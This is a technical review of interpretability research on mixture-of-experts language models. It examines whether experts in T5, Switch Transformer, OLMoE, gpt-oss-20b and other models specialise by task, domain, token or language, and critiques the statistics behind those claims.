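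Zhang and colleagues used MoEfication only to group T5's neurons and still ran all of them. They divided each layer into 16 experts to match the Switch Transformer they studied. For each sub-function, they had already listed the top 1% of neurons in each layer by average precision (AP). If experts have functions, the neurons on the lists for one function should be concentrated in a few experts.

Their null hypothesis is that each list's neurons are spread over the experts at random, independently of the other lists. The number of a list's neurons in one expert then follows a hypergeometric distribution, like the number of red balls in a handful drawn from an urn of mixed colors. For each expert, they added up these numbers over all the sub-functions of a function. The sum has no simple exact distribution, so they approximated it with a binomial. An expert counts as a functional expert if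 the probability of a total at least that high under the null hypothesis is below 0.001.

They then report two figures for each function:

share = E_f / E

degree = (rᵢ / n_E) / (Mk / N)

E_f is the number of functional experts among the E experts. The second formula gives the modularization degree of expert i. In it, rᵢ is that expert's total, n_E is the number of neurons in an expert, M is the number of sub-functions, k is the length of each list, and N is the number of neurons in the layer. The reported degree is the average over functional experts.

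A layer of 3,072 neurons divided into 16 experts has 192 neurons per expert. The top 1% is 31 neurons, so the lists for the eight tasks have 248 entries in total. An even spread would put 15.5 entries in each expert. By the binomial approximation, an expert needs about 30 entries to pass the 0.001 cut-off. T5's functional experts for tasks had an average degree of 3.276, which corresponds to 51 entries.

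Those 51 entries could come from as few as seven neurons, each appearing on nearly all eight lists, and the other 185 neurons in the expert could be useless for tasks. Even if the entries were 51 different neurons, almost three-quarters of the expert's neurons would be on none of the lists. "Task expert" therefore means an expert with more task neurons than usual, which may also contain many other neurons.

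Zhang and colleagues compared the real experts with random groups of the same size, averaging over 1,000 random divisions. Each cell gives the share of functional experts, followed by their degree.

| Trained model and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer, random groups | 0.226 / 1.038 | 0.052 / 0.652 | 0.003 / 0.066 |
| Switch Transformer, built-in experts | 0.354 / 1.490 | 0.260 / 1.560 | 0.219 / 1.604 |
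| T5, random groups | 0.252 / 1.203 | 0.061 / 1.031 | 0.007 / 0.221 |
| T5, MoEfication groups | 0.338 / 2.000 | 0.214 / 2.686 | 0.120 / 3.276 |

The real experts score higher in every column. But for word senses, random groups produce about two-thirds as many "functional experts" as Switch Transformer's own experts. The evidence is much stronger for tasks, where the share is 0.219 for the real experts and 0.003 for random groups.

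### Why random groups pass so often

With a cut-off of 0.001, only about one random group in a thousand should pass, but roughly one in four did for word senses. The null hypothesis is wrong for these groups because the lists are not independent. In a trained model, a neuron that separates one pair of word senses often separates others too, so any group that contains such a neuron also gets many list entries.

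In the extreme case, if all eight task lists contained the same 31 neurons, each neuron would count eight times. An expert with four of them would have 32 entries, enough to pass. A random group of 192 neurons has about a one-in-eight chance of containing at least four of the 31.

The problem is worse for word senses, which have 529 lists. An expert in the example layer would be expected to have about 1,025 entries and would need only about 1,125 to pass, so one neuron on 100 lists could supply the whole excess. For tasks, one neuron can supply at most eight of the roughly 15 extra entries required, which helps explain why random groups rarely pass as task experts.

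A second test by Zhang and colleagues supports this explanation. When they tested each sub-function separately, so that no correlated lists were added together, random groups passed 0.1% of the time, the expected rate. Built-in experts passed 10% to 14% of the time in Switch Transformer, and MoEfication groups passed 3% to 4% of the time in T5. The clustering is real, but the p-values for whole functions are far too small. A better p-value for an expert would be the fraction of random groups whose total is at least as high.

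The degrees are also hard to compare across functions. To count as functional in the example layer, an expert needs a degree of at least 1.1 for word senses, about 1.4 for facts and about 1.9 for tasks. The reported degree would therefore rise from word senses to facts to tasks even if the neurons were equally concentrated. When sub-functions are tested separately, the degrees in Switch Transformer are almost the same (1.97, 2.03 and 2.03). In T5 they still rise in the same order (2.33, 2.99 and 3.52), so its task neurons may really be more concentrated.

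The degrees for random groups look lower than they should because Zhang and colleagues recorded a zero whenever there was no functional expert. In T5, 0.7% of random groups qualified as functional experts for tasks, so a layer of 16 groups would contain at least one about 11% of the time. If the zeros were averaged in layer by layer, an average of 0.221 implies that the qualifying groups had a degree of about 2, which is a fairer figure to compare with 3.276.

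Some of the clustering in T5 may also come from MoEfication itself, which groups neurons that tend to fire together. Such neurons rank texts in a similar order, so they will have similar AP on almost any labels, including meaningless ones. The best neurons for detecting sentences with an odd number of letters, for example, would probably be clustered too. A comparison with random groups cannot reveal this effect, but repeating the test with shuffled labels would show how much of the clustering it causes. Switch Transformer's experts are better evidence in this respect, because nobody chose them by looking at activations.

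### Scoring an expert by the average of its neurons

For their other experiments, Zhang and colleagues needed one score per expert. They used the average AP of all its neurons. This can hide a small group of very good ones. Suppose 10 of an expert's 192 neurons have an AP of 0.9 and the other 182 are at chance, 0.5. The average is

(10 × 0.9 + 182 × 0.5) / 192 = 0.52

An expert in which every neuron scores 0.53 would rank above it, though none of its neurons is any use alone.

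They did check that the average picks out roughly the same experts as the test for functional experts. They ranked experts by average AP and scored the ranking, again with AP, where 1 means that every functional expert ranked above all the others. The scores were between 0.89 and 0.93 in T5, and between 0.73 (for tasks) and 0.96 (for word senses) in Switch Transformer. So the average is usually adequate for finding functional experts in these models, but reporting the number of strong neurons as well would be safer.

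### Disturbing the experts

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model uses its functional experts, which clustering doesn't show. They divided each of T5's last four layers more finely, into 96 experts, and ranked the experts by their scores on four tasks: film-review sentiment, grammatical acceptability and two kinds of paraphrase. They then added random noise with a variance of 4 to every neuron in the top experts.

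Disturbing 10% of the experts in those layers, or about 3% of all experts in the model, lowered T5's average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about the level of random guessing. Accuracy also fell on five tasks that were not used in the ranking, including inference and reading comprehension.

Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the experts generalise. It could equally mean that the experts are not specific to tasks. Perhaps they respond to the format that all these prompts share, or perhaps they are necessary for T5 to process any text, like the experts in converted T5-Small that ran on most inputs. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could disturb the same experts and measure ordinary text prediction, or disturb the experts for word senses and measure performance on the tasks. They should also disturb random experts, because the T5 experiment had a control with random neurons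 but not random groups.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed the 10% of neurons most important for code or mathematics from six mixture-of-experts models, which brought scores in those subjects close to zero. As a control, they removed 10% of the neurons at random, which lowered scores by at most 15.9 points on any task.

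In T5, disturbing whole experts also did more damage than disturbing the same number of top-ranked individual neurons, once the proportion disturbed exceeded 6%. Zhang and colleagues infer that neurons in an expert cooperate, but there may be a simpler explanation. Neurons that fire together may well write in similar directions, which would concentrate the noise and could make it more harmful even if the neurons worked independently. Suppose two neurons have output vectors of length 1 and each receives noise with a variance of 4. The noise has a variance of 4 in each of two directions if the vectors are at right angles, but 8 in one direction if they point the same way. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from another text would be a less disruptive test.

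The experiment on Switch Transformer was different because its router picks one expert per token. The researchers restricted the routers in the last four layers to either functional experts or the same number of non-functional experts. The model had not been trained on the tasks, so they fine-tuned it on 128 examples of each task, adjusting only the routers and the output vectors in those layers. The table gives average accuracy over eight runs.

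| Task | All experts | Without functional experts | Functional experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (CoLA) | 72.11 | 72.96 | 73.14 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 53.94 | 50.94 | 56.24 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 75.83 | 75.18 | 77.24 |
| Inference (RTE) | 65.66 | 65.30 | 65.43 |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 75.16 | 76.19 | 78.34 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 77.14 | 76.80 | 78.26 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.79 | 92.10 | 92.53 |
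| Average | 73.23 | 72.78 | 74.45 |

The standard deviation across runs ranged from about 0 to 4 points, depending on the task. With eight runs and seven tasks, a difference between two averages would typically vary by about 0.4 points by chance. The loss of 0.45 points without functional experts is therefore about the size of the noise. The difference of 1.67 points between the two restricted models is about four times the noise, so it is probably real, although MNLI alone accounts for almost half of it.

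This supports the claim that functional experts are a slightly better starting point for learning a task from a few examples, but not that they are necessary. The other experts did nearly as well after fine-tuning, and on grammar and question answering they did better than the full model. Fine-tuning also weakens the test, because the remaining experts can learn what the missing ones would have contributed.

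### Do experts settle before neurons?

To see when functions appear, Zhang and colleagues trained T5 and Switch Transformer from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved each model every 5,000 steps. For every sub-function, they ranked a layer's experts by average AP and calculated the rank correlation between consecutive saved versions. They did the same for individual neurons.

The correlation for experts reached 0.9 after about 15% of training, while neurons took until about 75%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the modular structure forms first and the function of each neuron stabilizes later. The share of functional experts also rose early and then stayed fairly level, though in Switch Transformer it fluctuated around step 20,000. They suggest that training is harder because experts learn nothing from tokens the router doesn't send them, and that it may be better to start with a dense model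 and make it sparse later.

Experts may group word senses differently at different depths. In the lowest expert layer of Switch Transformer, senses of similar words tended to have the same best experts. The correlation between word similarity and shared experts quickly reached 0.6 and stayed there, but in higher layers it ended near zero.

However, experts could appear to settle first simply because averages are steadier than their parts. Suppose that the lasting differences between neurons' scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, and each score also fluctuates at random by 0.03 from one saved version to the next. The correlation between versions is then

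0.05² / (0.05² + 0.03²) = 0.74

Averaging over 192 neurons shrinks the fluctuation to 0.03/√192, or about 0.002. If the lasting differences between experts are 0.01, their correlation is 0.96. Averaging therefore makes experts look more stable than individual neurons, even though nothing about them was learned earlier.

Zhang and colleagues compared the experts with random groups, which also settled later than the experts. This doesn't remove the problem, because random groups all have nearly the same average, so small fluctuations easily change their order. In the example, their lasting differences are only 0.05/√192, and their correlation is 0.74, the same as for single neurons. T5 has a further problem, which is that the groups came from the final version of the model. Their neurons were grouped because they fire together at the end of training, but they may not have done so at the start.

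In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked two larger models: OLMoE, which has built-in experts, and OLMo, which is dense. They scored each neuron by how much adding its output raises the log-probability of the right answer to a factual prompt. In OLMoE, the importance of whole layers settled within 100,000 of its 1.2 million training steps. The list of the most important 1% of neurons took much longer to settle. The overlap between lists from consecutive saved versions (the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either) was 27% at 70,000 steps, 17% at 200,000 and 44% at the end, when about 61% of the neurons on one list were also on the other.

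In OLMo, the overlap peaked at 10% and fell to 5% by step 600,000, so its top neurons never settled. This doesn't fit the idea that neurons always settle late in training. The two models also differ in size and training data, so their experts may not explain their different results. The layer results have the same weakness as the expert results, since a layer's importance combines many neurons.

### A retest on three open model families

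Zhou and colleagues returned to the question in November 2026 with OLMoE, OpenMoE and Instella, which all have built-in experts. They measured importance instead of predictivity:

importance = √(Σ (g · a)²) × |w_out|

For each token, g is the weight that the router gives the neuron's expert, a is the neuron's activation, and |w_out| is the length of the neuron's output vector. If g is 0.5 and 0.3 on two tokens and a is 4 and 5, the products are 2 and 1.5, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 2.5. With an output vector of length 2, the neuron's importance is 5. An expert's importance is the sum of its neurons' importance scores. The researchers calculated the scores for text from eleven domains, such as code, medicine and law, and compared the rankings at different points in training.

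| Comparison | Correlation for neurons | Correlation for experts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, adjacent versions in pre-training | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| OpenMoE, adjacent versions in pre-training | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| OLMoE, first and last versions in pre-training | 0.337 | 0.433 |
| OpenMoE, first and last versions in pre-training | 0.450 | 0.526 |
| OLMoE, adjacent stages of post-training | 0.997 | 0.998 |
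| Instella, adjacent stages of post-training | 0.997 | 0.999 |

Between adjacent versions of the model, the ranking of experts changed less than the ranking of neurons, which agrees with the earlier result. But between the first and last versions of pre-training, the experts' ranking changed almost as much as the neurons' did. High agreement between adjacent versions therefore doesn't mean that the experts' roles are final, because small changes can add up.

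There are 33 steps between OLMoE's first and last versions. If each step's changes were unrelated to the others, multiplying the typical correlations across those steps would give an overall correlation of roughly 0.13 for neurons and 0.71 for experts. The actual correlations between the first and last versions are 0.337 and 0.433. The neurons therefore ended up closer to where they began than their individual steps suggest, as would happen if some of their changes were later undone, while the experts drifted further than expected. The calculation is only indicative, because the steps are unequal in length and the correlations are summarised slightly differently, but it fits the idea that much of the extra instability of neurons is fluctuation.

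Measurement noise can't explain all the changes in neuron importance. The largest 1% of changes in OLMoE went in the same direction on separate texts 89% of the time, compared with 71% for all changes. Changes in routing don't fully explain them either. Zhou and colleagues found 240 cases in OLMoE where at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts but the neuron correlation was below 0.90. On new text, 209 of these still met both conditions. In these cases, most of the change came from importance shifting among neurons in the same expert.

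Domain-specific sets of neurons already existed in the earliest version of OLMoE, after about 0.4% of pre-training, although training kept changing which neurons belonged to them. Their early presence is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts always specialise before neurons. But Zhou and colleagues measured importance by domain, while Zhang and colleagues measured how well neurons predict labels, so the earlier result could still hold for word senses or tasks.

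Post-training changed the rankings little except during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after the base model, which lowered the neuron correlation to 0.972 in OLMoE and 0.853 in Instella. For later stages, such as training on preferences, the correlation was above 0.99. At least some labels given to a base model's neurons are therefore worth rechecking after supervised fine-tuning.

### Llama-type models

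T5's groups depend on ReLU, which most newer models don't use. In *Configurable Foundation Models*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis of neurons to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which have gated neurons. They used chat conversations, each labelled with one of seven abilities: coding, mathematics, linguistics, general knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. For each conversation, they averaged the absolute value of each neuron's activation over all tokens, then computed AP as before.

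The best neurons for coding, mathematics and translation scored above 0.8 in most layers, where chance would be about 0.14 with 1,000 conversations for each of seven abilities. The texts for these three abilities look least like ordinary English, so a neuron could score well by responding to code symbols or foreign words. Ignoring the sign of activations could hide a neuron whose positive and negative activations have different functions.

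They then set the top 5% of neurons for each ability to zero and measured the rise in perplexity on all seven abilities. This tests specificity better than the T5 experiment because it shows how each removal affects the other abilities. Perplexity generally rose most for the ability whose neurons they removed. But removing the knowledge neurons in Llama, or the translation neurons in Mistral, badly affected all seven. Xiao and colleagues suggest that those sets included neurons that are active on most inputs. It would be sensible to filter out such neurons, since a neuron can respond somewhat more to translation and still be needed for all the others.

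The top neurons for different abilities were largely distinct, although those for translation and linguistics overlapped more than chance would predict. Xiao and colleagues take this separation as a sign that the models could be divided into modules, but they leave the grouping of neurons to future work. Separate lists of neurons don't establish that there are experts, because the coding neurons could be spread evenly over every group that fires together, and then no group would be a "coding expert".

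Shilov and colleagues later grouped neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that influence the same predictions, and the resulting communities are a closer equivalent to experts. Their method doesn't rely on exact zeros, and it allows groups of different sizes. Zhang and colleagues had named the equal size of their own experts as a limitation. To compare the two approaches directly, researchers could count how many of Llama's coding neurons fall in each community, then repeat the count with randomly filled communities of the same sizes.

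## Reading an expert's role from the tokens sent to it

In a model with built-in experts, researchers can record the router's choices without looking inside the experts, so the most common way to identify an expert's role is to count the kinds of tokens the router sends it. If most Python code goes to expert 12, for example, researchers might label it the Python expert. Counting takes little compute and works on any open model, but studies using it disagree about what experts specialise in.

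### Routing share and overall load

An expert's routing share for a domain, such as code or medicine, is the fraction of the domain's tokens that the router sends to it. Its routing share for a token type, such as "Sunday", is the fraction of that token's occurrences that it receives:

share(E, domain) = N(E, domain) / N(domain)

share(E, token type) = N(E, token type) / N(token type)

Here N(E, ·) is the number of tokens sent to expert E, and N(·) is the total number of tokens. In a layer that runs two of its eight experts on each token, even routing would send each expert 25% of the tokens in every domain.

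A high share may only mean that the router sends many tokens to the expert in general. The table shows two experts from an invented layer of this kind, tested on equal amounts of text from three domains.

| | Code | Medicine | Law | All text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A, routing share | 60% | 57% | 63% | 60% |
| Expert B, routing share | 5% | 30% | 10% | 15% |
| Expert A, share ÷ share of all text | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1 |
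| Expert B, share ÷ share of all text | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 1 |

B favours medical tokens, because its share of them is twice its share of all tokens. A handles more medical tokens than B, and its share in the medicine column is more than twice the even rate. But that large share doesn't show that A is the medical expert, because A receives about 60% of all tokens.

Some studies instead measure the fraction of an expert's tokens that come from medicine, which is 32% for A and 67% for B. Dividing by medicine's share of the whole text, one third, gives 0.95 and 2.00 again. Without that division, nearly every expert would look like a code expert in a corpus that was 80% code. The ratio is unreliable for experts that rarely run, because an expert that received only four tokens, three of them medical, would score 2.25.

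Correcting for load doesn't solve every problem with counting. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, point out that researchers choose the domains in advance, and that labels such as "maths" are very coarse for a layer with 128 experts. The labels also apply to whole documents, while the router decides token by token, so even the story in a word problem about a train journey counts as maths. Counts also leave out how much weight the router gives each expert, and using the weights helps only partly. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most heavily weighted expert gets 23% of the router's weight on average, but the expert that contributes most to a given feature of the layer's output supplies 51% of the positive contributions to that feature.

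### Experts that follow domains or tokens

In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) found clear domain specialization among the experts of OLMoE-1B-7B, which runs 8 of its 64 experts per layer on each token. Even routing would send each expert 12.5% of a domain's tokens, but one expert in the first layer received nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv papers. The load was much more balanced on C4, a general web crawl, so it is unlikely that such experts are simply used heavily on all text.

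They ran Mixtral-8x7B on the same domains and found that each expert received close to 25% of the tokens in every domain, which is the share it would get if routing were even. They suggest that this is because Mixtral's developers made its experts from a dense model, so all the experts started out alike. According to *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), Mixtral's developers had also reported that routing seemed to follow syntax more than topic. Lasy and colleagues repeated that analysis on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, using about ten million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, a large text collection. After correcting for load as in the table above, they found that most of the ratios were close to 1, although a few experts strongly favoured GitHub code or arXiv papers.

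According to *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026), DeepSeek-V3 is another model whose developers report different experts for different domains. The developers also removed the model's top experts, arguing that this should reduce performance more in a model with better specialised experts. However, it would also reduce performance in a model that relied on a few general-purpose experts.

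Domains differ in their vocabulary, so an apparent domain preference could be a preference for certain words. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in layer 7 of OLMoE by recording the router's top choice for each token type. One expert received 98% of the occurrences of "Jesus" and 80% of the occurrences of "Holy". Another received every "Sunday" and every "Christmas". A third received 91% of the occurrences of "brother" and was also among the three experts most active on books, where family words are far more common than in scientific papers. Some of these percentages may rest on very few cases, because the analysis included token types that occurred only ten times. In later layers, the router's choice depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the input token.

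*OpenMoE* (2024) reports an even stronger link to tokens in the model of the same name. The model's experts showed little preference for particular domains or programming languages, but a clearer preference for natural languages. The router sent certain token types to the same few experts almost regardless of context, which the paper calls "context-independent specialization". Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick dispute that this is a general property of experts. They compared the experts that gpt-oss-20b chose for the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context. The choices overlapped heavily in the first layer but less in later ones. They believe that OpenMoE's result came from insufficient training, but a test of one word in a different model is weak evidence for that.

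In a broader comparison, Lasy and colleagues predicted which experts the router would choose, using either the token alone or sparse autoencoder features of the residual stream, which also reflect the context. The scores are F1, and both models run one eighth of their experts on each token.

| Information used | OLMoE-1B-7B, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.56 | 0.30 |
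| Current and previous token | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Token identity therefore explains much of the routing in OLMoE but considerably less in gpt-oss-20b. Differences between models may partly explain why the domain and token accounts conflict.

Zhou and colleagues offer a way to combine the two accounts. They used six models and nine groups of text covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. For each group, they listed the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most to the layer's output. Two samples from the same group shared 58–74% of their listed neurons, while samples from different groups shared 15–24%. Much of this gap remained when they looked only at token types that occurred in every domain, so differences in vocabulary can't fully explain it.

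Zhou and colleagues then looked for experts that held a disproportionate number of one domain's neurons. Their combined routing share was 4 percentage points higher for that domain than for others in Qwen1.5-MoE, and 26 points higher in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They conclude that an expert serves several domains but receives more tokens from those whose neurons it holds. Some of this agreement is automatic, because a neuron's importance score rises whenever the router uses its expert more. When they divided each neuron's score by the number of tokens its expert had received, the median correlation between an expert's neurons and its routing preferences fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38, depending on the model.

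### A common core, and experts for languages

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a few experts receive most of the router's weight in every domain. They studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains. In each layer, they looked for experts that ranked among the top k in more than 80% of the domains, where k is the number of experts the model runs per token. Of these, they kept the experts with the best combinations of high average rank and steady rank across domains. These "standing committees" had between one and five members. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a committee of four of the 64 routed experts received 70.5% of the router's weight. The router sent words such as "the" and "which" to committee members in several domains, but spread technical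 terms over many experts.

This is hard to reconcile with the even load that Muennighoff and colleagues found in OLMoE on web text. The likely reason is that *The Illusion of Specialization* by default records the router's choices only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same text, such as "Answer:". If these did, the router was choosing experts for the same token each time, just before the model named a letter, so similar choices across subjects would be unsurprising. Zhou and colleagues found that format itself affects which neurons are important. The important neurons for multiple-choice and free-form text on the same subject overlapped by only 35% on average, compared with over 60% for two samples in the same format.

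A further test of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages again found small committees, which held between 12% and 66% of the router's weight. *The Illusion of Specialization* lists the web-text and MMLU committees for 14 layers. Of the 28 web-text members, 8 also belonged to the MMLU committee in the same layer, compared with about one expected by chance. Some experts therefore seem to be used heavily on very different texts, but most of a committee's membership depends on the input.

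Wang, Xu and colleagues also switched off the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the three layers they highlight, MMLU accuracy fell from 39% to 12%, 9% and 3%, and the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. They acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with removing random experts or others used equally often, so disrupting any heavily used part of the layer could cause similar damage.

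Language is a cleaner test than domain, because translations keep the topic the same. Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, ran matching Hebrew and English passages, largely from TED talks, through Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B. Their index compares an expert's average router weight on the two languages:

index = (a_Hebrew − a_English) / (a_Hebrew + a_English)

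An expert counts as Hebrew if its score is above 0.1, English if it is below −0.1, and shared if it is in between. The threshold is low, since an expert counts as Hebrew if its weight is 22% higher on Hebrew than on English.

| Model | Hebrew | English | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, original | 28 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen3, after more training on both languages | 22 | 19 | 87 |
| Nemotron, original | 18 | 16 | 94 |
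| Nemotron, after more training on both languages | 0 | 1 | 127 |

The extra training, on about 60% Hebrew and 40% English text, reduced the original models' tendency to send Hebrew tokens to a narrow set of experts in the final layers. So an expert's preference for a language may partly reflect how little the model has seen of one of the languages.

The counts are of expert numbers, not individual experts. Bar Joseph and colleagues averaged the index for each expert number over all layers, but expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next. If the two had indexes of 0.6 and −0.6, the average would be 0 and "expert 5" would count as shared. If researchers counted each layer's experts separately, the proportion that lean towards a language could be considerably higher than in the table.

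### One subject or many

Text contains far more kinds of material than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. Lasy and colleagues compare the domain specialisation hypothesis, that an expert handles related kinds such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, with the superposed specialisation hypothesis, that the kinds it handles are mostly unrelated. One expert in their results responds both to instructions at the start of C and C++ programs and to spices and herbs.

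One reason to expect an expert to handle a mixture of unrelated topics extends the argument for superposition in neurons. A token about spices is rarely also about C++, so an expert could contain a separate mechanism for each with little interference. Mechanisms for two medical topics would more often be active at once and interfere with each other.

The other reason is load balancing. Developers usually add a penalty to the training loss when the router uses experts unevenly, because otherwise a few experts tend to get most of the tokens and the rest learn little. If a training batch is mostly legal text, this penalty pushes the router to spread legal tokens over all the experts, which discourages any one expert from specializing in law. The argument is weaker if batches are varied. OLMoE's batches have four million tokens, enough to include many domains, so the argument applies to it only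 if training balances the load over much smaller portions of a batch. OpenAI has not reported the batch size for gpt-oss.

To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues looked at the features that best predict when the router selects an expert:

1. Use a sparse autoencoder to break the residual stream into features.
2. For each token, calculate the expert's margin, which is its router score minus the score it has to beat to be selected.
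3. Estimate how much each active feature raises this margin, by multiplying the feature's activation by the slope of the margin along the feature's direction.
4. Rank the features by how much more they raise the margin when the expert is selected than when it is not, and keep the top 20.
5. Have a language model describe each feature, sort the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning, and count how many clusters the expert's 20 features fall into.

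They take the domain hypothesis to predict one cluster per expert, and the superposed hypothesis to predict a number approaching 20. The average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. If 20 features fell at random into 50 equally large clusters, they would occupy

50 × [1 − (49/50)²⁰] = 16.6

clusters on average. By this standard, an expert's features are more closely related than a random set, but far too varied for a single narrow subject.

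Both reference values are questionable. The clusters are unlikely to be equally large, and unequal sizes lower the number expected by chance. If five clusters each held 12% of the features and the other 45 shared the rest equally, chance would give about 12, close to the observed values. Shuffling the real features among the experts would give a proper baseline. The prediction of one cluster is too strict for the domain hypothesis. With 50 clusters, anatomy and diseases could easily be separate, so a medical expert's features might fall into several clusters, though 11 would be a lot.

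The result could also be affected by the rule that assigns each feature to at most one expert, the one for which it scores highest. Lasy and colleagues use this rule so that the lists bring out what distinguishes the experts. But gpt-oss-20b runs four experts on each token, so a feature will often help to select several. Suppose experts A and B both respond mainly to Python functions, loops and imports, and A scores slightly higher on all three. A would keep these features, and B's list would contain only weaker ones, perhaps about postal addresses and spices. B would then look like a mixture of unrelated things even though its strongest features all concerned Python. The rule could also make experts look more coherent, by removing general features such as punctuation from most lists. Lasy and colleagues report no cluster test without the rule, so its effect on the 11.3 is unknown.

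They also tested their descriptions of experts on new text, which provides separate evidence. For each expert, a language model wrote a description based on passages for the expert's 45 best features. Another model then used the description to judge which of 100 passages contained tokens sent to the expert, as 15 of them did. On gpt-oss-20b, the descriptions scored an average F1 of 0.49. Checking whether a passage's highlighted tokens were among the 100 tokens most often sent to the expert scored 0.30, and answering "yes" every time would score 0.26. On OLMoE, the descriptions scored 0.60 and the token check 0.34.

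Part of the improvement from 0.30 to 0.49 comes from having a language model write a description at all. Descriptions based on ordinary passages that activated the expert, not divided by feature, already scored 0.42. They were too broad, with a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.81. Dividing the passages by feature raised precision to 0.47 and lowered recall to 0.64. This fits the idea that experts have several separate triggers, but even with the better descriptions, about half of the passages predicted to go to the expert did not.

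Zhuo and colleagues reached a different conclusion by measuring what experts contribute to a layer's output. They found that experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B mostly specialize in narrow subjects, such as Java code. The two results come from different models. They also needn't conflict, because the features that lead the router to pick an expert can differ from the features the expert produces.

### Similar inputs get similar experts

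Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain routing without assuming that experts have subjects. A router computes its scores by multiplying the token's hidden state (the normalised residual stream vector that enters the layer) by a matrix P, with one row per expert. Because this operation is linear, a small change in the hidden state can change the scores only slightly. For two tokens with hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ, they prove the bound

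‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠᵣ‖ · ‖Πᵣ(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Πᵣ)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

Πᵣ keeps the r directions that account for most of the hidden states' size and variation. The left side is the distance between the two tokens' router scores. The first term on the right is how strongly the router can respond to those directions, multiplied by how far apart the tokens' hidden states are along them. The last term covers all other directions and is usually small. If two hidden states are close, the right side is small, so the router scores must be close too.

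For example, suppose that a router for two experts, A and B, uses the first entry of the hidden state as the score for A and the second as the score for B, and ignores the third. The hidden states (3, 1, 0) and (3.1, 1, 0) get nearly the same scores. But (3, 1, 9) gets exactly the same scores as (3, 1, 0), although the two are far apart. So similar hidden states are sufficient for similar scores but not necessary, although the paper's abstract calls them necessary too. In the paper's measurements on five models, tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, but so did some tokens with different ones.

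Similar scores also don't guarantee the same experts, because the router picks only the highest-scoring ones. If the eighth and ninth experts have scores of 2.00 and 1.99, a tiny change can swap them. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only the main 1,200 of 2,048 directions, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked one changed for more than 40% of tokens.

They also analysed what load balancing does to the router. In their simplified model, each hidden state is hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where μ is common to all tokens and the differences ξᵢ average to zero. A balancing penalty compares the router's average weights with an even split over the E experts. When the scores are small, the weights depend on them almost linearly, so the effects of ξᵢ cancel in the average and the penalty is approximately

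‖Pμ − mean(Pμ)‖² / E²

The load-balancing loss is smallest when μ, the part the tokens have in common, adds the same amount to every expert's score. For instance, adding 2 to the scores of both experts A and B doesn't change which one scores higher, whereas adding 2 only to A's score would favour A on every token. Load balancing therefore trains the router so that μ doesn't affect which expert it chooses.

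In gpt-oss-20b, the hidden states in a text become more alike in later layers, but the router scores don't. The router responds only weakly to the direction the hidden states share. Trinity-Mini and Moonlight don't show this pattern. Their developers trained them without a balancing penalty but also used a different optimiser, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalty.

The result may explain an earlier finding that experts lose their specialisation when training balances the load within small batches. In a batch of legal text, the tokens share a legal subject, so the load-balancing penalty would teach the router to ignore it. Lasy and colleagues expect the same outcome. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, also found that the training method mattered more than the type of router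 in small models trained on Wikipedia text. Linear and cosine-similarity routers gave about equally specialised experts when the rest of the training was the same, including a penalty on both underused and overused experts.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick then show how poorly routing matches human ideas of similarity. They took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of expert use. When different models answered the same question, about 60% of the experts on either list were on both, as when two lists of 20 experts have 15 in common. The overlap was about the same for one model's solutions to different questions, and considerably higher for its repeated solutions to the same question.

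The writer's style therefore seems to affect routing about as much as the question does. But every text compared was a solution to a mathematics problem, so the experiment can't show whether mathematics uses different experts from, say, law. In a separate test, the same researchers found that a mathematics text and a general web text tended to have less similar hidden states than two texts from the same collection, which would lead the router to use different experts for them.

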